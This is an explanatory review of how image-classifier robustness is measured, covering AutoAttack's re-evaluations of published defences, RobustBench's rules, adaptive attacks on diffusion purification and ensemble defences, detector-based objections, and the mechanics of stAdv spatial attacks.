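Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic networks from recent papers on defences, 43 of them trained for L-infinity and six for L2. For 48 of the 49, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported. It fell by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight of those. The largest drop was on an MNIST network, from 64.25% to 0%. Of the 36 networks that did not fall by more than 10 points, 30 changed by between 1 and 7 points, so the typical paper overstated its robustness only modestly. Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, which may explain some of the small differences.

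The one exception was a network by Qin and colleagues. Its robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack, slightly above the 52.81% reported in their paper. But the paper's figure came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, which needs far more computation than AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein also reported how each attack did alone. They measured an attack's worst failure as the most by which its robust accuracy exceeded the lowest robust accuracy among the four attacks on the same network.

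| Attack | Networks where it alone beat the published figure (of 49) | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 70 points |

The figure for Square Attack covers only the networks in the main results. The paper's appendix includes a network by Pang and colleagues on which Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy and targeted APGD left 0.01%, a shortfall of about 88.5 points. Targeted APGD is the most dependable of the four attacks on these networks. But the shortfall only compares the attacks with one another, so it can't reveal a network on which all four did badly.

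Square Attack's effectiveness depends heavily on the data set. It gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for the lowest, on all nine MNIST networks. On most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it was weaker, with accuracy roughly 6 to 10 percentage points higher than under the best attack.

AutoAttack's result on one of the MNIST networks can be checked against an independently proven bound. Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained the network to be provably robust, and a verifier showed that its true robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so AutoAttack missed an adversarial example on at most 64 of the 10,000 test images. Under targeted APGD alone, its accuracy was 94.88%.

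### Two defences attack by attack

The CIFAR-10 results for two defences show why Croce and Hein wanted attacks that work in different ways. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly.

| | Zhang and Xu (2020) | Xiao et al. (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 90.25 | 79.28 |
| Reported in the paper | 68.7 | 52.4 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 71.40 | 39.99 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 37.54 | 32.34 |
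| FAB, targeted | 38.99 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 66.88 | 20.44 |
| AutoAttack (union) | 36.45 | 18.50 |

An evaluator who tested Zhang and Xu's network with cross-entropy APGD alone would have measured 71.40% robust accuracy and might have called the published 68.7% conservative. Square Attack, which has almost nothing in common with APGD, would have seemed to confirm the published figure with a result of 66.88%, but both measurements were about 30 points too high. The failure of cross-entropy APGD here points to gradient masking. Square Attack's greater success also hints at this, because it is a black-box attack and APGD is a white-box one.

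Zhang and Xu's network had the highest published robust accuracy, 68.7%, of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255. Under AutoAttack it ranked seventeenth, more than seven points below the network from Mądry and colleagues, which was already two years old. Targeted APGD, the best single attack, left 3,754 of the 10,000 images correctly classified. All four attacks together left 3,645, so the other three broke 109 images that targeted APGD had missed.

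The ranking of the attacks reversed on Xiao and colleagues' network, where Square Attack did best and FAB didn't break a single image. In this defence, each layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, which makes the output jump. These jumps conflict with FAB's assumption that the classifier is roughly linear near the image, whereas Square Attack doesn't need the output to vary smoothly.

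Even here the gradient-based attacks broke 194 images that Square Attack had missed. But Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report in *RobustBench* that Square Attack broke over a thousand images that the other three attacks had missed, lowering accuracy by more than 10 points.

Some of the images that survived did so by chance, because Square Attack is random and AutoAttack runs it only once. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

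### What each attack adds

Many of the 2020 networks had weak defences, and AutoAttack's later stages may matter less on stronger ones. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an ablation study, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. It used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four networks from RobustBench. Three of the networks rely on adversarial training, and the fourth, a sparse ResNet-18, relies on obfuscated gradients.

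The table shows the percentage of images for which the attacks had found an adversarial example by each stage. The attacks used an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and no random starting points.

| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Sparse ResNet-18 (masked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 64.3 |
| + APGD, targeted DLR | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 75.6 |
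| + FAB | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 75.6 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 86.5 |

After the two APGD stages, FAB and Square Attack together fooled one more image in 1,000 on one of the three adversarially trained networks and none on the other two. They also took most of the running time. On the WideResNet, the APGD stages took 556 of the full sequence's 2,449 seconds. Random starting points and expectation over transformation made almost no difference on these networks. Expectation over transformation averages gradients over random draws, and Athalye and colleagues used it against randomised defences. Square Attack mattered more on the masked network, where it increased the share of images fooled by 10.9 percentage points.

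Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two attacks aren't worth the computation on networks that don't obfuscate gradients. That is fair when the evaluator already knows that gradients aren't obfuscated, for instance when comparing several versions of standard adversarial training. But nobody knows this beforehand about a new defence, and Square Attack is the part of AutoAttack most likely to reveal obfuscation. Leaving it out would have overstated the masked network's robustness by 10.9 points, with no sign of the error.

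The case against FAB is also weaker than it looks in the table. Melis and colleagues always ran FAB after targeted APGD, so they measured what it added to a very similar search, not its strength alone. In the 2020 evaluation, FAB was the best single attack on several CIFAR-10 networks. On one by Wang and Zhang, it reduced robust accuracy to 31.19%, compared with 33.61% for targeted APGD and 29.35% for all four attacks combined. The ablation also covered only CIFAR-10, so it doesn't apply to Square Attack's strong results on MNIST.

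### RobustBench

RobustBench, the public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organisers run the evaluation themselves, at the usual budgets. Croce and colleagues restrict which networks may enter. A network must

- have gradients that are generally not zero, which excludes defences that round pixel values to a few levels;
- give the same output every time for the same image, which excludes randomised defences;
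- classify without running an optimisation procedure on each image, which excludes defences such as Defense-GAN.

These rules closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break the rules usually make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness, and that no standard test evaluates such defences reliably. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if a reliable test appears. RobustBench does accept networks with proven robustness.

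An entry also needs a publicly available paper, and its developers must share the trained network with the organisers, though not necessarily with the public. If the developers have run AutoAttack themselves, the organisers may list the entry temporarily without having the network, but they mark the result as unverified.

Because of the case of Xiao and colleagues, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the white-box attacks reached. The leaderboard flags such entries as potentially unreliable, and in 2021 Xiao and colleagues' network was the only entry flagged. Outsiders can submit results from stronger attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest known accuracy in a separate column.

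First place depends on that column. As of April 2026, the network by Bartoldson and colleagues leads the CIFAR-10 L-infinity table with 73.71%. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same network after training and scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. When evaluators ran APGD with a smooth approximation of that operation's gradient, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the network without it. If RobustBench used only AutoAttack, it would show MeanSparse improving accuracy by 1.57 points, but the best available evidence shows no improvement.

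The network with the highest score at 8/255 in the 2020 evaluation, 59.53%, now ranks 36th. Scores on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, have risen by a similar amount, from 28.42% to 42.67% under AutoAttack. A later attack, MALT, lowered the leading CIFAR-100 result only to 42.66%, according to RobustBench. MeanSparse again scored higher under AutoAttack, with 44.78%, but again fell to second place under the adapted version of APGD, with 42.25%.

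## When does AutoAttack itself overstate robustness?

MeanSparse lost its lead on RobustBench only when evaluators adapted APGD to it. AutoAttack can't adapt to a defence in this way, and its standard version attacks every defence as if it were a deterministic classifier that predicts the class with the highest logit. If a defence works differently, AutoAttack can greatly overstate its robustness, even within the perturbation budget tested.

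One recent kind of defence gives a ten-class network twenty outputs, a real one and a "dummy" one for each class. Training steers unaltered cats to "cat" and adversarial examples made from cats to "dummy cat". When a dummy output is highest, the defence reports the matching real class, so the altered cat still comes out as a cat. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, point out that AutoAttack only tries to push some other logit above the true one. The dummy's logit is the easiest to raise, and raising it achieves nothing. With K real classes, and y + K as the dummy for class y, a real error requires

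$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i$$

Yu, Feng and colleagues therefore wrote a loss that lowers both scores on the left and adjusts their weights during the search. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a leading defence of this kind had a robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under the new attack.

### What an adaptive attack changes

An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient, and think testing only against them is "of very limited utility".

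The dummy-class attack changes the loss. Other adaptive attacks, such as those of Athalye and colleagues, change how the gradient is computed, replacing a step that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation. The simplest approximation assumes the step leaves its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works well against blurring and JPEG compression because they barely change an unaltered image. It works much less well against defences that rebuild the image with a diffusion model, because these change even unaltered images substantially.

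The best stand-in also varies among simpler defences. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried several with the same 50-step attack. Against thermometer encoding, ignoring the non-differentiable step left 18.5% accuracy, while a small trained network left 3.7%. Against a defence that uses JPEG compression, ignoring that step worked better, leaving 9.6% accuracy compared with 14.9% for the network.

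For randomised defences, the usual adaptation is again to average gradients over random draws, and the number of draws needed depends on the defence.

An adaptive attack designed by a defence's own inventors can also be too weak. Yao and colleagues report that in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they studied, although each had come with an adaptive attack.

### Searching for adaptive attacks automatically

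Yao and colleagues noticed that experts build most adaptive attacks from the same parts, so they wrote a program to search for good combinations. It can choose among eight basic attacks, including APGD, FAB and Square Attack, set their parameters, and combine them with five kinds of loss, each in targeted and untargeted forms. While searching for adversarial examples, it can also remove a layer of the network or substitute another gradient for the layer's own. An example counts only if it also fools the unmodified defence.

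Trying every combination on every image would take too long, so the program first picks the modification of the network that most helps a standard APGD attack. It then tries 64 attack configurations on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one configuration is left. To choose the next attack, it repeats the process on the images that the network still classifies correctly. The result is usually a sequence of three attacks.

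Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 CIFAR-10 defences. On ten of them, it lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. Its attacks on the other 14 were about as strong as AutoAttack's and typically twice as fast. The table shows six of the results as percentages of images still classified correctly.

| Defence | Budget | AutoAttack | Searched attack |
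|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz et al., with a detector for adversarial examples | 0.03 | 77.64 | 26.87 |
| Xiao et al., with adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.91 | 17.70 |
| Wu et al., with random rotation added | 8/255 | 49.53 | 41.99 |
| Guo et al., image transformations | 4/255 | 22.30 | 12.14 |
| Wu et al., adversarial training only | 8/255 | 60.04 | 60.01 |
| Gowal et al., adversarial training only | 8/255 | 62.80 | 62.79 |

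The two largest gains needed extra computation. The Stutz defence kept 39.54% after the usual sequence of three attacks and fell to 26.87% only after eight. On the Xiao defence, the search gained just 1.35 points under its normal time limit. The 17.70% figure required 30 seconds per image for each attack, and the resulting attack ran for 2,280 minutes, compared with AutoAttack's 157. Some of AutoAttack's error on unusual defences may therefore come from its limited computation as well as its fixed design.

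On the five leading RobustBench networks tested, all adversarially trained, the search never lowered accuracy more than 0.08 points below AutoAttack's score. Yao and colleagues explain that these networks change how training works but add no new mechanism to attack, and that the search was also limited by its building blocks, since every attack it found for these networks was a variation of APGD. The small gains are therefore good evidence that AutoAttack's scores are hard to improve on with known methods, but not that the scores are exact.

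The search can also miss attacks that an expert would find. It reduced the accuracy of a detector-based defence by Hu and colleagues to 3.07%, while an attack designed by hand by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to 0%.

### Diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. A defence called DiffPure uses one to clean images before classification. It first adds random noise to the image x:

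$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here ε is fresh Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t sets how much of the original image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, ideally along with the attacker's changes, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Because the noise is new each time, the defence can label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

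AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised defences, which averages gradients over 20 random draws. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, found a flaw in how its code selects the final image. The code accepted an image as adversarial if the defence mislabelled it in a single check, even if it was the unaltered original. Suppose the defence mislabels an unaltered photograph one time in ten. If that happens during the check, AutoAttack records a success without attacking the photograph. The defence will probably label the same photograph correctly when the evaluator runs it again, which raises the measured robust accuracy.

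Liu and colleagues changed the code to check each candidate 20 times and keep the one the defence classified correctly least often. They tested DiffPure and two variants with a smaller diffusion model. The DDPM variant adds fresh noise both before and during cleaning, while the DDIM variant adds it only before. The figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent. The last column gives results for 20-step PGD with gradients averaged over ten draws.

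| Defence | AutoAttack, original code | AutoAttack, corrected | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11 | 56.25 | 55.96 |
| DDPM variant | 57.81 | 46.88 | 48.63 |
| DDIM variant | 50.20 | 40.62 | 44.73 |

The correction lowered the scores by 6 to 11 points, and by 0.6 to 6.5 points for L2 changes. On the DDPM variant, the corrected AutoAttack took nearly 25 hours, five times as long as PGD, so Liu and colleagues used PGD for their other tests.

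The flaw explains only part of DiffPure's overstated robustness. Its published robust accuracy was 70.64%. Earlier evaluations had often approximated the gradient through the cleaning process to save memory, while Liu and colleagues computed it exactly. When they also increased PGD to 200 steps and 20 draws, accuracy fell to 48.93%. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purification method, reports 45.83% for DiffPure, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another re-evaluation that found 46.84%. These three estimates are within about three points of each other, so the true figure under this kind of test is probably below 50%.

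Even this depends on what the attacker knows about the noise. The DDPM variant's robust accuracy was 47.27% when the attacker had to average over unknown noise and 16.80% when the attacker knew the exact random numbers in advance. Liu and colleagues conclude that the defence works mostly by hiding the most harmful direction rather than by cleaning the image. This still protects the model if the attacker can't predict the noise, so 16.80% is not the defence's robustness under the usual threat model.

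An attacker who can't predict the noise may still be able to submit the same image repeatedly. If the defence mislabels an image with probability q on each attempt, the chance of at least one error in n attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.1, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds about 65% of the time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) both argue that testing each adversarial example once underestimates this risk. *DiffHammer* adds that averaging gradients over all random draws can make an attack ineffective.

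Kassis and colleagues conclude that diffusion-based purification collapses under proper testing, but some of the most dramatic evidence comes from outside AutoAttack's threat model. *TARO* (2026), which proposes another purification defence, reports 0.0% robust accuracy for two standard purifiers under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, but notes that this attack limits how different the image looks rather than the norm of the change. The result shows a serious weakness, but it doesn't show that AutoAttack's score at 8/255 should have been zero.

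### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that uses no adversarial training. It shows the network four copies of each image at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, small shifts and colour changes. It also collects predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack on the final layer often leaves earlier layers closer to the right answer.

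A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers. The final score for a class is its third-highest result across the layers, so no single fooled layer can determine the answer. But the layer that supplies this score can change at every step of an attack, which makes the gradient unreliable for choosing the next step.

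Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that three such models combined reached 71.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack's randomised version at 8/255. With light adversarial training, the scores were 78.13% and 51.28%, above the leaderboard's best of 73.71% and 42.67%. The CIFAR-10 lead was uncertain because those tests used only 128 images, which alone gives a standard error of nearly four points. The CIFAR-100 tests used 512 images.

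Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the defence masks gradients, though it had seemed to pass a test for this. In that test, an attack that started from a blank image and targeted a particular class produced recognisable features of that class, as often happens on truly robust networks. But when they plotted the loss around an image, they found steep spikes that would trap a gradient search. They also retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original evaluation found one for only 60% of the images.

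To build a stronger attack, Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average while they searched for adversarial examples, then tested those examples on the full defence. The table shows the percentage of 100 images from each data set that the defence still classified correctly after each addition.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
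| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + search without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + averaging over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Searching without CrossMax gave the largest single drop on CIFAR-10, 21.4 points. None of these techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence now mainly requires applying known methods thoroughly, and that researchers who propose new defences should do this themselves before publishing.

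The table omits the networks with the highest published scores because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their larger models or the adversarially trained ones. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a smaller version with the official code. The larger models use the same mechanism, so their scores against unadapted AutoAttack are no longer credible. But adversarial training may have given some of them real robustness, and these results don't show how much.

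An early version of the re-evaluation ran several attacks in a row and mistakenly measured each one's budget from the previous attack's output, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. After Fort found the bug, Zhang and colleagues released a corrected version in which they saved the finished images and tested them with a separate program, because an adversarial example proves an error only if it stays within the budget.

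### Are AutoAttack's examples too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because it changes images so much that a simple detector would stop almost every attack in practice.

The test used a network with ordinary training. The detector computes a Fourier transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine patterns, and feeds the strength of each pattern to a random forest, a standard classification method. One version examines the image and another examines the network's internal feature maps. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images on which each attack fooled the classifier, and the percentage on which it also escaped detection. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack look for small changes under the L2 norm.

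| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Also escaped the image detector | Also escaped the feature-map detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| PGD | 99.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 53.33 | 47.00 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100 | 42.67 | 40.67 |

Lorenz and colleagues also found that AutoAttack became easier to detect at higher resolutions. The image detector missed 11.00% of AutoAttack's examples on 32-pixel ImageNet images and 4.33% on 64-pixel images, while it missed about half of DeepFool's at both sizes. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (Shah, Khakhi and colleagues, 2021) shows the same contrast with a similar detector, which was 99% accurate against PGD on CIFAR-10 but only 50% accurate against DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet.

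The results are weaker evidence against AutoAttack than they seem. On an undefended network, APGD breaks almost every image, and it is not designed to keep its changes small. Few images therefore reach FAB, the part of AutoAttack that, like DeepFool, searches for small changes.

The success measure also does not count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every image would stop every attack and get a perfect score. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, the published figures imply that the image detector flagged about 8% of the unaltered ones when it was trained to catch AutoAttack. Its performance against DeepFool was close to chance.

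The more important reply is that adding a detector creates a new defence, and an attacker who knows about it can look for images that fool both the classifier and the detector. *SpectralDefense* (2021), which introduced the Fourier detector, leaves open how well it performs against such an attack. The Stutz defence shows how much this can matter, since it scored 77.64% under AutoAttack but 26.87% under attacks that the search had fitted to it. Against Hu and colleagues' detector, the search succeeded with a relatively weak version of PGD because the weaker attack didn't make the classifier suspiciously confident.

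Lorenz and colleagues' own table supports this reply. An evaluator who tested the classifier and feature-map detector with AutoAttack alone would find that 0.33% of attacks succeed. DeepFool, which also wasn't designed to evade the detector, succeeds 47% of the time. AutoAttack is therefore far too weak for testing a system with a detector, rather than unrealistically strong.

The objection identifies a real limit, because a low AutoAttack score shows that a classifier makes errors but doesn't show that an attacker could exploit them in a product with other safeguards. Researchers still cite the objection for this reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities, mentions it when explaining why its main test uses FGSM and PGD. The paper also says that AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without robust training to below 10% accuracy, which left little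 to compare. That is a fair reason to rank such networks with a weaker test, but using one doesn't make them more robust.

### A minimal test

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a final one, and most of the failures here are consistent with that. AutoAttack can show that a defence is not robust, but a defence that survives it still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

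Their claim is weaker for randomised defences. In 2020 they also called AutoAttack suitable for these, because it had lowered the published accuracy in all nine cases they tested, by more than 10 points in seven. But a minimal test should at least match a standard attack, and on two defences AutoAttack fell short of PGD. On DiffPure, the randomised version of AutoAttack with the selection flaw left 62.11% accuracy, while PGD with averaging left 55.96%. On "Ensemble everything everywhere", AutoAttack left 61.8% and a long run of PGD left 54.0%.

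RobustBench bans randomised defences, which would have kept both out of its main ranking, and Croce and colleagues welcome outside evaluations partly to stop new defences from being tuned to AutoAttack. But authors can still run AutoAttack themselves and compare the result with the leaderboard, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan did. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a paper on another diffusion-based defence, acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of such defences, but still uses it, with full gradients, aiming for a fair comparison with adversarial training. The comparison isn't fair if AutoAttack's error is a fraction of a point for adversarial training and ten points or more for diffusion-based defences.

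## What do spatial attacks such as stAdv expose?

A better-adapted attack finds more errors within a budget, but it can't find errors that the budget excludes. Spatial attacks look for some of those. They move an image's pixels, often by less than the width of one pixel, instead of adding noise to their values. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced the best known of them, stAdv. (A different Xiao led the work on the defence that Square Attack broke.)

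### How stAdv moves pixels

For each pixel of the altered image, stAdv chooses a displacement (Δu, Δv), which is the horizontal and vertical distance to the point in the original image where the pixel gets its colour. Together, the displacements form a flow field. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so its flow field has 2,048 numbers, compared with the 3,072 colour values that a noise attack can change.

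Most displacements point to a spot between pixels, where the original image has no value. stAdv fills the gap with bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{(i)} = \sum_{q \in N(u,v)} x^{(q)}\,(1-|u-u^{(q)}|)\,(1-|v-v^{(q)}|)$$

Here (u, v) is the spot that pixel i points to, and N(u, v) contains the four pixels around it. If the spot lies 0.3 of a pixel to the right of one pixel and 0.2 below it, that pixel gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Its neighbours to the right, below and to the lower right get 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. The weights change gradually as the spot moves, so the attack can compute how a small change in any displacement would affect the classifier's output.

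Each new pixel value is an average of nearby original values, so it can't fall outside their range. Small displacements change nothing in a patch of uniform colour, so stAdv can only change the image where neighbouring pixels differ, above all at edges. Xiao and colleagues found the largest displacements near the outlines of digits and objects.

### A small shift at a sharp edge

Take a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, black on the left and white on the right. Let every pixel take its new value from a spot a distance d to its right. The third pixel now mixes black and white:

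$$(1-d)\times 0 + d \times 1 = d$$

The other values stay the same. With d = 0.25, the row becomes 0, 0, 0.25, 1, 1, 1.

The largest change to any value is therefore d, so the shift exceeds the L-infinity budget of 8/255 once d is more than about 0.031 pixels. At a softer edge, where neighbouring values differ by 0.5, the limit is about 0.063 pixels.

The L2 budget is only slightly looser. If the edge runs the full height of a CIFAR-10 image, the shift changes three colour values in each of 32 pixels by d, so the L2 distance is d√96, or about 9.8d. This exceeds the usual budget of 0.5 when d is above about 0.051.

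Conversely, faint noise in a clear blue sky stays within the L-infinity budget, but no small displacement can produce it. An L-infinity attack and a small spatial attack therefore search different sets of images, neither of which contains the other.

### The trade-off between error and smoothness

If every pixel could move independently, the result would often look ragged. stAdv therefore searches for a flow field f that minimises the sum of two terms:

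$$f^* = \arg\min_f \; L_{\text{adv}}(x,f) + \tau\, L_{\text{flow}}(f)$$

The first term is a misclassification loss adapted from Carlini and Wagner. For a chosen wrong class t, with z_i the logit of class i on the altered image, it is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\big)$$

This is the target class's deficit in logits, and it falls to zero once the classifier picks the target. The second term adds up the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels p and q:

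$$L_{\text{flow}} = \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

The weight τ sets how much smoothness counts, and Xiao and colleagues used 0.05 in their main experiments. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that chooses better steps by estimating curvature from recent gradients.

If one pixel moves by 0.1 and its four neighbours stay put, L_flow is 0.8, because the sum counts each pair twice. The weighted penalty is then 0.04, which is tiny compared with a 5-logit gap between the target and the leading class. But if every neighbouring pair in a CIFAR-10 image differed by 0.1, the penalty would be almost 20. The attack can therefore make a few local distortions with little penalty, but not jitter the whole image.

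The penalty depends only on differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, so it limits how unevenly pixels move but not how far. Moving the whole image by three pixels adds no penalty. The objective also sets no upper limit on unevenness or distance, which is a problem when evaluators want to compare results.

### The original experiments

stAdv almost always succeeded against networks with ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues reported success rates of 99.95%, 99.98% and 100% on three MNIST networks, and 99.56% and 98.84% on two CIFAR-10 networks. For ImageNet, they showed examples but gave no success rate. One example is a photograph of a mountain bike that the classifier labels as a goldfish, a Maltese dog or a tabby cat, depending on the flow field. Nearly 90% of the displacement was on the bike, although the photograph contained other objects.

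These rates show that the attack works. Because nothing limited its changes, though, the more informative quantity is how much distortion it needed.

The results against adversarial training are harder to interpret. The paper's description suggests that Xiao and colleagues made their examples on undefended networks and then tested them on networks trained with PGD. The table shows the percentage of examples that succeeded.

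| Network trained with PGD | FGSM | Carlini and Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4 | 2.96 | 48.38 |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0 | 3.0 | 49.82 |
| MNIST, model C | 2.1 | 0.98 | 28.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 49.19 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9 | 13.90 | 31.6 |

The spatial examples did far better than the others, which fits the idea that L-infinity training prepares a network for noise but not for movement. But the comparison favours stAdv, because the other two attacks were held to an L-infinity budget and stAdv had no limit. Examples made on another network are also a weak test. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the wide ResNet on only 13.9% of images, whereas Mądry and colleagues' own PGD attack, run directly on a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, caused errors on more than half. The stAdv figures are probably also much lower than a direct attack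 would produce.

Blurring the images by averaging each 3-by-3 block of pixels restored the right label for 45% to 80% of the stAdv examples, depending on the network. But when Xiao and colleagues added the blur to the network and attacked the combination, stAdv succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

To check whether the images looked natural, Xiao and colleagues showed people an original photograph and its altered version side by side for two seconds and asked which was more realistic. In 2,740 judgements from 93 people, participants chose the altered image 47.01% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. This is good evidence that the altered photographs looked natural, but it doesn't automatically extend to 32-by-32-pixel images, on which the average displacement was about 13 times larger by the paper's own measure. For the photographs, they had also tried many values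 of τ to find the smallest deformation that worked.

### Penalised and capped versions

Robust accuracy needs a budget, and the original stAdv doesn't have one. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, criticised it on these grounds and proposed a limit on the length of every displacement:

$$\max_i \sqrt{(\Delta u_i)^2 + (\Delta v_i)^2} \le \epsilon$$

They set ε to about 1% of the image width, or 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10. At a black-to-white edge, that allows a pixel's value to change by 0.3, more than nine times the L-infinity budget. They also replaced L-BFGS with a version of PGD. Each step moves every displacement by a fixed length in the direction that increases the loss, then shortens any displacement that exceeds ε. The attack always applies the accumulated flow field to the original image, because repeated warping would blur it.

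Their version drops the smoothness penalty, so neighbouring pixels may move in opposite directions. In *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020) show that this can produce visibly pixelated images even when no pixel moves far. They therefore use two limits, δ for the largest displacement and γ for the largest difference between neighbours' displacements in either direction. Suppose a black and a white pixel sit side by side, and δ is half a pixel. If they move independently, both can turn the same grey and the edge between them vanishes. If γ is a quarter of a pixel, equal and opposite moves can be at most an eighth of a pixel each. The black pixel rises only to 0.125 and the white one falls only to 0.875, so the edge stays clear.

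Elastic attacks make the flow field smooth by construction. The attacker optimises a rough field within a limit ε and then blurs it with a Gaussian filter, so neighbouring displacements are always similar. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, a benchmark that covers many attack families, include an elastic attack and a version of stAdv that has both a cap and a penalty. The main versions differ as follows:

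| Version | Limit on displacement | Control of smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Original stAdv | None | Penalty with weight 0.05 |
| Zhang and Wang | 0.3 of a pixel | None |
| Ruoss and colleagues | δ | Fixed limit γ |
| *MultiRobustBench*, stAdv | ε, up to 0.1 | Penalty with weight 0.0025/ε |
| *MultiRobustBench*, elastic | ε on the field before blurring, up to 1 | Gaussian blur |

Two published results show how much these choices matter. Zhang and Wang tested a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks, which labelled 85.7% of unaltered images correctly and 45.6% under their spatial attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested a network with the same architecture and kind of training. It labelled 85.53% of unaltered images correctly but only 6.34% under stAdv with ε = 0.05. Both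 attacks ran for 20 steps. The networks are nearly equivalent, so the 39-point gap must come mostly from the attacks.

Values of ε can also mislead because papers may use different units. The 2025 attack's ε of 0.05 is probably in the coordinates of common image-warping software, which run from −1 to 1 across the image. On that scale, 0.05 is 0.8 of a pixel on a CIFAR-10 image. It is less likely to mean a twentieth of a pixel, because the attack would then do far more damage than Zhang and Wang's with a sixth of the budget.

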